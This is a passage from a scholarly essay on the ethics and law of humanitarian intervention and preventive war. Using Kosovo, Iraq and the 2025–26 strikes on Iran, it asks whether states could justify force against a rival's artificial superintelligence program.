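Kosovo was a province of Serbia, then part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, and most of its people were ethnic Albanians. In 1998 Serbian and Yugoslav forces under President Slobodan Milošević fought Albanian separatists there and drove civilians from their homes. That September the Security Council demanded a ceasefire in Resolution 1199, by 14 votes to none with China abstaining. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands All Parties End Hostilities and Maintain a Ceasefire* (1998), the Council expressed grave concern at the "excessive and indiscriminate use of force" by Serbian and Yugoslav forces. The resolution did not authorize anyone to enforce its demands.

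Peace talks in France failed early in 1999, and NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on March 24. NATO's members did not ask the UN Security Council for authorization because they expected Russia and China to veto it.

Two days later Russia, Belarus and India proposed a resolution that called the bombing a "flagrant violation" of the Charter and demanded that it stop at once. The Council rejected the draft by 12 votes to 3. Only Russia, China and Namibia voted for it. It needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if the United States, Britain and France had had no veto. Five of the twelve states that voted no belonged to NATO, and the others were Argentina, Bahrain, Brazil, Gabon, Gambia, Malaysia and Slovenia.

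The states that opposed the draft gave different reasons, summarized in the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Demand for Cessation of Use of Force* (1999). Britain's delegate called the bombing "an exceptional measure to prevent an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe." The American delegate said that more than 250,000 people, a tenth of Kosovo's population, were already displaced, and that refugees could destabilize neighboring countries. The Netherlands said the action followed from Yugoslavia's defiance of earlier Council resolutions. Slovenia's delegate said he would have preferred Council authorization, but that it had not been possible.

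Russia's delegate, Sergey Lavrov, called the humanitarian aim a "pretext." Yugoslavia's delegate said his country had been told to give up part of its territory or lose it by force, and that NATO had created a catastrophe rather than solved one.

NATO's supporters have treated the Security Council's rejection of a draft resolution condemning the war as a sign of approval after the fact. This is weak evidence, because declining to condemn a war does not authorize it, and some members may have voted no only because the text ignored what Serbian forces were doing. The Council was also a small sample of world opinion. China and India, which both supported the draft, together had more than a third of the world's people. In April 2000 the Group of 77, which represents most developing countries, rejected any "right" of humanitarian intervention. But the vote shows that NATO persuaded several governments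 outside the alliance that the danger to civilians was real, which Vietnam had not tried to do.

### "Illegal but legitimate"

The best-known judgment on the war came in 2000 from the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, set up on the initiative of Sweden's prime minister and chaired by Richard Goldstone, a South African judge, and Carl Tham, a former Swedish minister. The Commission found the intervention "illegal but legitimate," according to the copy of its report published by Balkan Witness. It considered the intervention illegal because the Security Council had not approved it in advance, but justified because NATO had exhausted diplomacy and the war freed Kosovo's Albanian majority from long oppression under Serbian rule.

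The first reason depends on a judgment about the negotiations. The Commission criticized NATO for negotiating under the threat of force, which itself violates the Charter, but concluded that the two sides' minimum demands could not be reconciled. It also held that Russia's rigid commitment to veto any enforcement was the major factor that pushed NATO to act without a mandate.

The second reason is less useful to a government deciding whether to attack, because nobody can know the outcome in advance. Serbian forces expelled hundreds of thousands of Albanians after the bombing began, so NATO failed in its stated aim of preventing a catastrophe. Most of the refugees returned within months, once Yugoslav forces had withdrawn. If Milošević had held out, observers might have judged the same decision differently.

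The Commission did not intend its phrase as a general license to intervene. According to RFE/RL, its report described Kosovo as "a valuable lesson of skepticism and caution" and called for clearer law. Dorf on Law's *Humanitarian Intervention* (2026) argues that state practice still does not support a right of humanitarian intervention, although such force can sometimes be morally justified.

### Mixed motives

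The skeptical case is older than either war. In 1971 India fought Pakistan and ended a campaign of mass killing in what became Bangladesh. Two years later the lawyers Franck and Rodley, in *After Bangladesh*, described a conflict between two aims of international law, peace and justice, and mostly favored peace. They found very few past interventions that seemed more humanitarian than self-interested, and they doubted that lawyers could write an exception for sincere interventions that other states would not exploit. They thought the decision to intervene in an extreme case was a moral one and should stay outside the law.

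Requiring pure motives would rule out nearly every intervention. *Humanitarian Intervention and Disinterestedness* (2007) points out that states' motives are always mixed, although many people consider a humanitarian act disinterested by definition. In Kosovo, NATO wanted to keep refugees from destabilizing the region and to show that its threats were credible. In Cambodia, Vietnam wanted a secure border and a friendly neighbor.

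In *Saving strangers*, a study that compares responses to interventions during and after the Cold War, Wheeler judges interventions mainly by what they do for the victims. A selfish motive does not disqualify an intervention unless the motive, or the means it leads the state to choose, undermines the rescue. For example, a state that invades to create a buffer zone might stop a massacre, but its motive would undermine the rescue if it left the killers in power beyond the zone. By this standard, Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia has a good claim to count as humanitarian, because overthrowing Pol Pot both served Vietnam's security and ended the killing.

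Wheeler's approach suits Cambodia because the killing was under way and observers could see it stop. It works less well for harm that has not begun, since nobody can check whether the attack saved anyone. Other governments then have to judge the attack more by what they think the attacker wanted, and they look for signs of pretext.

### Signs of pretext

| Sign | Vietnam in Cambodia | NATO in Kosovo |
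|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | Troops remained for more than ten years | 78 days of bombing, then a NATO-led force that stayed for decades under a UN mandate |
| Territory or other gain | No annexation, but a dependent government in Phnom Penh | No annexation; Kosovo declared independence in 2008, and most NATO members recognized it |
| Consistency across cases | Vietnam had once backed the Khmer Rouge and said little about their killings before the border war | Leading members had not intervened in Rwanda's 1994 genocide |
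| Outside review | Vietnam boycotted a 1981 UN conference on Cambodia | NATO members accepted UN administration of Kosovo but contested the World Court's jurisdiction over the bombing |

A long stay by foreign troops is weaker evidence of ulterior motives than it seems. The Khmer Rouge regrouped along the Thai border with Chinese weapons, so an early Vietnamese withdrawal might have let them return to power. Vietnam's critics were helping to sustain the danger that Vietnam gave as its reason for staying. NATO's troops remained in Kosovo far longer than Vietnam's did in Cambodia but aroused less suspicion. The main difference was that Yugoslavia had agreed to the force and the Security Council had authorized it in June 1999.

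Inconsistency is also ambiguous evidence of a government's motives. A state that failed to help in Rwanda may still have been sincere about Kosovo, where the risks were lower and its bases were closer. A government invites more suspicion when it ignores crimes for years and objects to them only once it has another reason to fight. It invites still more when it emphasizes a humanitarian reason after its original reason has collapsed, as happened after the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

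Accepting outside review is probably the best of the four signs, because a government hiding its real aim has the most to lose from being reviewed. It is also one of the few that others can check before an attack, because how long the attacker stays and what it gains become clear only years later.

### The responsibility to protect

NATO broke the rules on the use of force in Kosovo, and many people were glad it had. To address this problem, Canada sponsored a commission, which proposed the responsibility to protect (R2P) in 2001. Under R2P, each state has a duty to protect its own population, and if it is unwilling or unable to do so, the responsibility passes to other states acting through the UN. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister who co-chaired the commission, has stressed that force also has to meet conditions much like those of the just-war tradition.

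Governments endorsed a narrower version of the responsibility to protect (R2P) in the UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome*, which applies it to four crimes: genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Military action needs the Security Council's authorization. The doctrine creates no new exception to international law, the philosopher Peter Singer and Savita Pawnday, who directs an R2P advocacy center, write in Project Syndicate's *The Responsibility to Protect and the War Against Iran* (2026).

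In the 2005 text, states also left out the 2001 commission's proposal to cover overwhelming natural or environmental catastrophes that a government could not or would not deal with. When France's foreign minister invoked R2P in 2008 after Myanmar's rulers obstructed aid to cyclone victims, China and senior UN officials rejected the idea. Others have tried to extend the doctrine to dangerous technology. *Does the "responsibility to protect" include nuclear disarmament?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2013) argued that no government can protect its people from nuclear weapons, so that duty falls to the international community. Governments have not adopted that reading either.

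### The humanitarian argument for stopping an AI program

No government or leading scholar appears to have invoked the responsibility to protect as grounds for attacking an AI program. The closest anyone has come is *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They want an international ban on frontier AI development and accept that member countries may need to use force against a country that presses ahead. If any cause could justify limited military action, or even war, they write, "saving the human race ought to qualify." They also describe such force as self-defense by countries whose own survival is at stake.

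A stronger version of this argument treats the rival's citizens as people in need of rescue. A government that lets a company build an ASI nobody can control is exposing its citizens to death without their consent. Even if it means them no harm, it is failing in the duty on which R2P rests. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a loss of control could endanger human survival whoever wins the race, so the danger extends to everyone else. The philosopher Huemer (2020) argues that by the time an existential risk looks imminent, it may be too late to stop. A strike on a data center might kill a few dozen people, while an uncontrolled ASI could kill billions if the forecast is right. A coalition that had given up ASI itself and let outsiders inspect its own data centers could carry out the strike, and would stop using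 force once the project ended. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds provisions against misuse of such force.

The argument's weak point is its forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares regard building ASI with anything like current methods as global suicide, and on that premise almost any effective strike would be proportionate. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, have also repeatedly warned of extinction, according to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defense think tank. But warning of a risk is different from expecting disaster, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that a government might gamble if it thought ASI had a 95 percent chance of bringing great power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Such a government would see a strike on its program as an attempt to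 deny it that power, and its allies might agree.

An attack on an ASI project would also come before the harm it was meant to prevent. NATO's case was partly preventive, since its governments spoke of averting a catastrophe, but Serbian forces had already displaced a quarter of a million people. Rendall and his colleagues doubt that states would go to war over activity that looks harmless. An article from the Carnegie Council adds the moral objection that defenders of any preventive force have to explain how a state can be liable to attack for aggression it is only expected to commit. This is harder to explain with AI, because the developer may intend no aggression.

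The danger also does not fit the four crimes that R2P covers. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and crimes against humanity require an attack directed against civilians. A developer who loses control of a system by accident commits neither. If a government planned to use its AI to exterminate a population, R2P would apply because of that plan, whatever the weapon. Human rights law may fit better, though it does not justify the use of force. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the right to life obliges states to regulate dangerous AI as a precaution, a duty each government has within its own territory.

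An attack on an ASI project would also differ from humanitarian intervention in who is being saved. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention* defines such intervention as rescuing people who are not the intervening state's own nationals. A state that attacked an ASI project would be saving its own people too, and probably thinking of them first. That makes its fear more believable, since governments usually care more about their own citizens than about foreigners. But it also turns the humanitarian claim back into a claim of self-defense, for which Article 51 still requires an armed attack.

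The closest developed model for a humanitarian argument against an AI program is *A Duty to Prevent* (Feinstein and Slaughter 2004), which proposed a corollary to R2P under which states would act together to keep nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from rulers who face no internal checks. Feinstein and Slaughter reasoned that mass murder is the same evil whether a regime kills people one at a time or in an instant. They preferred early, peaceful measures and allowed force only as a last resort. Ideally the Security Council would authorize it, followed in order of preference by regional organizations and coalitions of the willing. The argument could in principle be extended to ASI, but Feinstein and Slaughter limited the duty to cases where it could do some good, and said that it applied to North Korea but not to China. The leading AI programs are in China and the United States, and the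 duty would not cover the United States either, because its government faces internal checks.

Evans replied in *Uneasy Bedfellows* (2004) that the proposal could destroy R2P while it was still new. His commission had reserved force for large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing that was happening or immediately expected, whereas Feinstein and Slaughter would allow it on much weaker evidence of danger. He also objected to judging countries by their type of government instead of their conduct. He did not rule out force against more distant threats, but he thought it needed more multilateral support when the threat was less imminent and the evidence weaker. By that rule, a strike on an ASI project would need a great deal of support, since experts disagree about both the timing and the danger. Broad support would also help answer the complaint in *Democratising Risk* that people who study existential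 risk speak for humanity while holding values that most of humanity does not share.

An attacker's treatment of its own AI program would probably affect whether others believed its humanitarian claim more than anything it said. Few governments would accept that it was trying to save humanity if it bombed a rival's data centers while still training frontier models at home. The claim would be far more credible if the attacker had already stopped training them and opened its sites to inspectors, but it would then have given up its lead before knowing whether the rival would follow.

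## The 2003 invasion of Iraq and the ethics of preventive war

In March 2003 the United States and Britain led an invasion of Iraq, mainly to remove chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. The invasion remains the usual example of a preventive war fought on false grounds. It also led philosophers to take up a subject they had neglected. Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, reports finding only two articles on preemptive or preventive war when he searched the main index of philosophy journals in early 2003.

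### The case for invading

President George W. Bush's administration had set out its reasoning in the National Security Strategy of September 2002. *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, the strategy's chapter on weapons of mass destruction, describes the massing of armies or fleets as the usual sign of an imminent attack. The administration argued that terrorists and rogue states would give no such warning because they could hide their weapons and deliver them covertly. It concluded that the United States had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to these enemies' aims and capabilities.

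In October 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney came close to dropping the requirement of imminence altogether. He scorned critics who said the threat from Saddam Hussein had not been imminent, and asked since when tyrants had announced their intentions.

The administration never tested the doctrine's legality. Its letter to the Security Council at the start of the war mentioned defending the United States but relied mainly on earlier Council resolutions. Resolution 678 had authorized force in 1990 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the region. Resolution 687 had set the terms of the 1991 ceasefire, which required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction. Washington and London argued that Iraq's violations had revived the 1990 authorization. They also cited Resolution 1441 of November 2002, in which the Council unanimously found Iraq in "material breach" and offered it a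 final opportunity to comply.

France, Russia and many international lawyers replied that only the Council could decide to resume a war it had suspended. The American ambassador had told the Council that Resolution 1441 contained no "automaticity" about the use of force. The United States, Britain and Spain then sought a further resolution, but dropped it in March 2003 when they could not get it passed. They said they had never legally needed it, but this was harder to believe after they had asked for it. In September 2004 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, called the invasion illegal.

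### The missing weapons and the change of reasons

The administration was right that Saddam wanted a weapons program but wrong about what he had. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles by the time they left, just before the invasion. The Iraq Survey Group, the large American-led team that took over the search, found none either. According to the Hoover Institution's *Preemptive Strikes and Preventive Wars*, American intelligence finally concluded that Saddam wanted to recreate his weapons program, but that it had been destroyed in 1991.

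The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) predicted that even an American consensus for another preventive war would be "close to impossible." The United States still bombed Iran in 2025 and 2026, so losing credibility did not stop it from using force.

Kenneth Roth observed in *Humanitarian Intervention and the Iraq War* (2004) that, as the search for weapons failed, American and British leaders increasingly justified the war by pointing to the overthrow of a brutal government, a reason they had mentioned only occasionally before the war. Roth was then the executive director of Human Rights Watch, which had taken no position on the invasion. Because the war's supporters were now calling it humanitarian, he judged it by his organization's tests for humanitarian intervention.

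The first of these requires mass killing that is under way or about to begin. Roth (2004), in *War in Iraq*, estimates that Saddam's government had killed or "disappeared" at least a quarter of a million Iraqis over 25 years. An intervention in 1988, when the government slaughtered some 100,000 Kurds, would have met this requirement. By March 2003 the killing had subsided, and Roth found no evidence that Saddam was about to resume it. He also thought other governments should have tried prosecuting Saddam before invading.

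Roth accepted mixed motives but wanted the humanitarian one to be dominant, because a war's purpose affects how a government fights it. The US Army's chief of staff had predicted that the occupation would need several hundred thousand troops, but the Pentagon's civilian leaders sent about 150,000, too few to contain the disorder that followed. Roth thinks that a government mainly trying to help Iraqis would have prepared better.

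Cole (2004), in *Humanitarian Grounds for Iraq War*, condemned how the administration had pursued the war but rejected the claim that the war had no humanitarian grounds. Saddam's record provides such grounds if past atrocities count. Roth excludes them, arguing that war should stop mass murder rather than punish it, and that without this limit a government could invade over crimes that had ended years before.

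### Oil and regional power

Many critics believed the weapons were a pretext for controlling Iraq's oil or dominating the Middle East. The evidence for the oil motive is circumstantial. Iraq had some of the largest reserves in the world. Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, who ran the Pentagon during the invasion, had signed a public letter in 1998 that urged Saddam's removal and listed the world's oil supply among the things he endangered. After Baghdad fell, American troops guarded the oil ministry while looters stripped other public buildings. Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, wrote in 2007 that the war was largely about oil, though he later said this was his own reason for supporting it, not the administration's.

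The contracts Iraq offered for its biggest oil fields in 2009 fit poorly with an American plan to take the oil. American companies won only a few, and Chinese, Russian and European companies won several. Iraq kept ownership and paid the companies a fee for each barrel. If the United States had mainly wanted more Iraqi oil on the market, lifting sanctions would have been far cheaper than a war.

The evidence for a regional aim is better, because officials talked about it. They hoped that a democratic Iraq would transform the Middle East, and some wanted to make the country an ally. They could also have had a real fear of Iraqi weapons, and American troops left completely in 2011. The record suggests mixed motives more than a single hidden one.

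Bad faith shows more clearly in how leaders presented the intelligence. Luban (2004), in *Preventive War*, cites a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study that documents misleading claims, including some in a speech Bush gave in Cincinnati. He adds that honesty is separate from accuracy, since a government could have argued honestly from good intelligence that proved wrong, or dishonestly about weapons that existed.

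### Walzer and the balance of power

Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the best-known modern work in the just-war tradition, argues that a state may attack first once it faces what he calls a sufficient threat. A threat is sufficient when the enemy plainly intends to do harm, is preparing actively enough to make that intention dangerous, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. According to Dipert, Walzer thought in the fall of 2002 that Iraq did not yet meet these criteria but would if it resisted further economic and diplomatic pressure.

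Walzer wanted to rule out wars against a rival that was merely growing stronger. European statesmen had long defended such wars as a way of keeping the balance of power. Luban restates their argument as two premises, that the state's security is worth defending and that fighting now is better than fighting later on worse terms. Walzer replied that states acting on these premises would fight endless, pointless wars, and that nobody could know enough to calculate whether fighting early was better. He also objected that the argument makes starting a war an ordinary part of politics. States are always forming alliances, moving troops and developing weapons, and if these can justify an attack, governments lose sight of how different killing is from negotiating.

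In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan challenges the idea that an attack must be imminent to justify force against it. He imagines a patient who will be completely paralyzed in about a week. An old enemy has written detailed plans to kill him then, the police do not believe him, and he has nowhere else to go. Killing the enemy now seems justified, although the attack is days away. Walzer's test can allow this, since the enemy has shown his intent and made plans. It less easily allows an attack by a state that has strong secret evidence of a threat but no visible preparations to point to. A defender of Walzer could answer that governments rarely know as much as McMahan's patient, and that other states can check visible preparations.

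A rival's AI training run would probably meet only the last part of Walzer's test. Waiting might increase the risk, but training a general-purpose model does not reveal an intention to harm anyone. A state that attacked to keep its rival from reaching AGI first would be repeating the balance-of-power argument, with computing power in place of armies. It could add that AGI might give the winner a permanent advantage and leave no chance to fight later. That would strengthen the claim that waiting is dangerous, but it would not show that the rival intends harm.

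### Luban's exception for rogue states

Luban also opposes a general right of preventive war, but he judges a rule by what would happen if most states followed it. He argues that a general right would allow too many wars, for example between India and Pakistan. States would also be acting on forecasts that reasonable people dispute and that leaders make badly under pressure. Nobody would learn afterward whether a forecast was right, because the war would have changed what happened next. The right would also create new threats, because each of two rivals would have to fear that the other might decide to attack. Each would then be a danger to the other and therefore a permitted target. Luban gives less weight to the risk that dishonest governments could exploit the right, because his other objections hold even if every government is sincere.

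He then considers the argument that Britain and France should have fought Hitler before Germany rearmed. Luban thinks it has force because Hitler's regime could already be seen preaching aggression, using violence at home and openly building up its army. He concludes that a state may attack a rogue state that poses a grave threat to it. Only the threatened state may act, so the exception probably does not cover the American war in Iraq. The threat must be a physical one to the state's people and territory, not to its standard of living, and its gravity must come from what the target is deliberately doing.

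In *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, Henry Shue (2005) replies that Luban underrates the spiral of fear that the strategist Thomas Schelling described during the Cold War. Shue argues that when states generally refrain from striking first, each can safely wait, and its waiting makes it safer for others to wait too. Once states expect first strikes, one may have to attack its rival in self-defense before the rival, also in self-defense, attacks it. Shue exempts only "predatory" terrorists from this argument, because they would attack whatever anyone else did and so cannot become more dangerous in response.

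Luban could answer that a regime like Hitler's also attacks no matter what others do. His exception would then hold in a few cases, if governments could tell such a regime from one that is merely hostile and afraid. They could not have done so using the Bush administration's definition of a rogue state, which included brutality at home and hatred of the United States.

Luban's limits exclude most reasons for attacking an AI program. They exclude falling behind in the AI market, which is an economic loss. They also exclude an accidental loss of control, the outcome that many AI researchers fear most, because the developer would not have caused the danger deliberately. The exception would cover an openly violent regime that was building AI for conquest, but only a state that the regime threatened could act. Shue's worry also applies to AI, since a government that expected to lose its data centers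 might attack its rival's first.

### McMahan on people who have not yet done wrong

McMahan also asks what the people killed in a preventive war have done to lose their right not to be attacked. He first makes the best case for such wars, arguing that all self-defense is preventive because nobody can prevent harm that has already happened. On this view, an attack in progress matters mainly as evidence that more harm is coming, and other evidence might be just as good.

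McMahan then imagines a five-year-old boy whose genes give him a more than 99 percent chance of becoming a serial killer. Locking the boy up for life might be permissible, he says, but it would wrong the boy, who has not done anything yet. In McMahan's sense, a person is liable to attack if force would not wrong them, and a prediction alone cannot make someone liable.

People can still become liable before they attack anyone, as the patient's enemy did by planning a murder. A state could become liable by committing an offense that also makes a later attack more likely, as Iraq would have done if it had kept banned weapons in breach of the ceasefire. McMahan considers the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor a strong example of justified prevention, although later evidence from Iraqi scientists weakens his premise that Iraq meant to use the reactor for weapons.

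In most preventive wars, however, the attack would hit soldiers in their barracks who know nothing of their leaders' plans. If those soldiers are not liable to attack, the attacker can only argue necessity: that it must wrong some people to prevent a much greater harm.

In a later chapter, *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, McMahan is more willing to hold such soldiers liable. They can be liable if they chose to join the army, would obey an order to fight, and have a government that will order them into an unjust war unless someone stops it. McMahan compares them to a careful driver whose car veers toward a pedestrian after a freak accident. The driver is not to blame, but she chose to do something she knew carried a small risk. If only one of the two can survive, he thinks the pedestrian may kill her.

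This seems to make liability a matter of luck, since two equally decent soldiers on opposite sides may differ only in what their leaders are secretly planning. McMahan answers that the liable soldier made a choice with a foreseeable risk and would go on to fight. But an attacker cannot know which individuals would refuse to fight, so some of the dead will not have been liable. McMahan would count them as unintended victims, whose deaths the attacker has to weigh against the harm the attack prevents.

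### Are AI workers liable to attack?

AI researchers fit McMahan's conditions less well than soldiers do. A researcher who helps train a system that might escape human control has knowingly taken a risk, like the careful driver in McMahan's example. But the driver becomes liable only when her car goes out of control. Nobody may kill careful drivers because one of them might someday hit a pedestrian. McMahan's account of preventive attack also requires a substantial probability that the person will become a threat, and experts disagree about whether AI researchers meet that condition.

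If the danger is instead a government's secret plan to use AI for conquest, the researchers are more like the soldiers in their barracks. Unlike soldiers, they have sworn no oath to fight, and most could resign. Those who knowingly built weapons for an aggressive government would have less ground to complain about being attacked.

On McMahan's account, someone who reasonably but wrongly believes that her work is justified may be blameless and still liable to attack. A researcher who sincerely thought her system was safe could therefore be liable if it was about to kill people and killing her was the only way to prevent it. Killing her would rarely be the only way, since an attacker could usually destroy the equipment without aiming at the staff.

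Electricians, guards and cleaners at a data center contribute very little to the danger. An attacker would have to justify their deaths as side effects and keep the number small. It could warn them to leave, but that would also give the developer time to copy the model weights to another site.

### Accountability before and after an attack

Moral tests do not settle who should apply them. In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane propose making governments answer for what they say before a war. They start from the rights of all people, including those a mistaken attack would kill and those inaction would leave in danger. They expect governments that know someone will check their claims to make them more carefully.

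A state that wanted to attack would first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial body review the attack afterward. If the reviewers found that the state had been wrong, it would face sanctions. States that had opposed the attack could also face sanctions if the evidence showed the danger had been real. If the Council blocked the proposed attack, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with its own system of review.

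Banta (2018), a critic of the approach, counts Buchanan and Keohane's proposal among the most sophisticated for preventive war, along with one by the political scientist Michael Doyle. The review they propose would have had a clear result in Iraq, where inspectors could search for weapons and report that there were none. But it is hard to imagine other states imposing serious sanctions on the United States. Buchanan and Keohane could reply that even a review without penalties would damage a government's reputation, and that the existing system has no such review.

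A good procedure also does not show that the people being bombed are morally liable to attack. In *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, McMahan welcomes most of Doyle's proposals for new laws and institutions but complains that Doyle largely overlooks an important moral constraint on preventive war. The complaint also applies to Buchanan and Keohane if they mean their procedure to be sufficient. If it is meant only to screen out bad proposals, a government would still have to meet the moral tests separately.

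The review would be harder after a strike on an AI program, because investigators might recover records or a partly trained model but could seldom establish what the finished system would have done. A coalition of democracies would also include the United States but not China, so Beijing would be unlikely to accept the coalition's approval of an attack on a Chinese program as impartial.

### How strong the evidence must be

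Dipert thinks the main question about preventive war is how much the attacker knows. He would permit such a war if the enemy will eventually launch an unjust attack that threatens the nation's existence and waiting would seriously increase the risk. The attacker must have strong, objective evidence that each condition holds, from sources with a good record. Dipert argues that people who accept ordinary defensive wars should accept preventive wars that meet this standard. Governments once relied on handwritten messages, which anyone could forge, to learn that they had been attacked, and modern surveillance may provide better evidence of a future attack than those messages did of a past one.

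On this view, imminence is a useful rule of thumb because waiting usually brings more information. Dipert sums up his position in a rough formula:

*J ∝ P × H × W*

Here *J* is how justified the war is, *P* is the probability of an enemy surprise attack, *H* is the harm the attack would do, and *W* is the danger of waiting. *P*, *H* and *W* must also each exceed a minimum.

To answer the objection that allowing preventive war would increase destruction, he ran computer simulations of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to attack or cooperate. Some strategies copied the opponent's last move. Others sometimes attacked first when the opponent was about to attack, but also attacked by mistake in 1 to 20 percent of cases. These preventive strategies often did better, and with certain settings they reduced the total destruction to both sides. Total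 destruction increased once the rate of mistakes rose much above 10 percent.

Dipert takes this as a hint that an attacker should be about 90 percent accurate. He admits that the figure was very sensitive to the payoffs he chose and that a game cannot prove what would happen between real states. His simulated players could also sometimes anticipate their opponent's next move, which governments find difficult. The simulations weaken the claim that a rule allowing prevention must make things worse, but they give little reason to trust the 90 percent figure.

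Dipert thinks it was highly rational to believe that Iraq had chemical weapons, but he doubts that those alone posed a great enough threat to meet his standard. He says the evidence for biological and nuclear weapons almost certainly fell short of that standard. McMahan, however, finds no good reason to have believed that Iraq had any of these weapons.

Dipert also proposes that a government's failure to persuade like-minded nations is strong evidence that its case is too weak, but he thinks the support of Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland was probably enough in 2003. That seems generous, because allies' agreement adds little confirmation if they rely on the same intelligence.

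Even good intelligence can miss crucial facts. Dipert describes American intelligence during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis as excellent. But according to another Hoover Institution essay, President John F. Kennedy's administration did not know that the Soviets had tactical nuclear weapons ready in Cuba and had let their commanders decide whether to use them. An American attack would probably have been catastrophic.

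### Counting false alarms

A hypothetical example shows how hard it would be to reach 90 percent accuracy. Suppose 1,000 AI programs are under suspicion and 100 of them are dangerous. If intelligence agencies flag 80 percent of the dangerous programs and 20 percent of the harmless ones, they flag 80 dangerous programs and 180 harmless ones. Only about 31 percent of the flagged programs are dangerous. If a state attacked every flagged program, more than two-thirds of its targets would be harmless, and it would still miss 20 dangerous programs.

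The numbers are invented, but they show which improvements would help:

| Quality of intelligence | Dangerous programs flagged (of 100) | Harmless programs flagged (of 900) | Share of flagged programs that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Detects 95% of dangerous programs | 95 | 180 | 35% |
| Wrongly flags 10% of harmless programs | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Wrongly flags 5% of harmless programs | 80 | 45 | 64% |
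| Wrongly flags 1% of harmless programs | 80 | 9 | 90% |

Finding more of the dangerous programs barely changes the result, because most of the errors are false alarms about harmless programs, which are far more numerous. To reach Dipert's standard, the agencies would have to cut their false-alarm rate from 20 percent to 1 percent.

A second source with the same error rates would raise the starting figure from 31 to 64 percent if the state attacked only programs that both sources flagged, but the state would miss 36 of the 100 dangerous programs. The improvement also depends on the sources being independent. Before the Iraq war, the American claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested mainly on one defector, who had made the story up.

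The result also depends on what share of programs is dangerous. The original intelligence would be right 80 percent of the time if half of them were, but only about 4 percent of the time if 1 percent were. There are too few frontier AI programs, and too little experience with them, to work out this share from past cases. Two honest governments could read the same intelligence report and reach opposite conclusions because they started with different views about AI.

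### Does the risk of extinction outweigh a low probability?

Someone who fears extinction could accept all these errors and still favor an attack. A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, far more than a strike on a data center would cause directly. McMahan leaves room for this argument because he thinks that "near-apocalyptic" harms, which would include extinction, are the only ones that could outweigh the certain killing in a preventive war once the attacker allows for uncertainty.

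Dipert's formula requires a minimum probability of harm, so the size of the harm cannot make up for weak evidence. A more serious threat lowers the required evidence somewhat, but he says never so far that a "somewhat likely" danger would justify war. A supporter of attacking could call this reckless when everyone's life is at stake. But without some minimum, any government with a frightening enough theory could justify starting a war, and Luban's objections to a general right of preventive war would apply in full.

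The simple multiplication is also valid only if the strike would remove the danger and have no other consequences. Suppose the strike lowered the risk of extinction by only a tenth, from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, because the rival rebuilt or another developer carried on. That would save 8 million expected lives. If the strike also created a 1 percent chance of a nuclear war that would kill a billion people, it would add 10 million expected deaths, more than it prevented. If it lowered the risk of extinction by a fifth instead, it would save 16 million expected lives, more than the war risk would take. A government considering an attack would have to choose between such estimates without any reliable way to measure the risks.

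## The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 and again from February 28, 2026. Both governments gave Iran's nuclear program as a reason, although Iran did not have a nuclear weapon. The attacks are the most recent examples of states using force against a rival's technology program. Unlike the invasion of Iraq, they allow a comparison over time, because the two governments justified attacks on the same country to the Security Council twice within nine months. The American reasons changed considerably between the two attacks.

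### The strikes of June 2025

On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. Israel began bombing on June 13 and the visit never took place, as Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*. Israel attacked more than 100 targets, including nuclear facilities, missile factories, command posts and leading figures in the nuclear program, according to L'Orient Today. Its UN ambassador, Danny Danon, told the Security Council that this was a "preventative strike," according to *Are Israel’s actions in Iran illegal?*

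Four days later Danon sent the Council a letter from Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, that made a more careful legal case. In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, Danon and Sa'ar (2025) describe an "existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear weapon and missile programs. They cite intelligence that Iran had sped up secret weapons work, the IAEA board's recent finding that Iran was breaching its safeguards obligations, and an Iranian plan to build 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years. They call the operation a last resort in an "ongoing armed conflict," but do not cite Article 51.

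The United States bombed nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on June 22, 2025. The US Mission to the UN (2025) told the Security Council that the United States had acted in collective self-defense of Israel, to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. The Mission described the action as "directed solely against the Iranian nuclear program." The fighting stopped on June 24, and President Donald Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites.

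### The war of 2026

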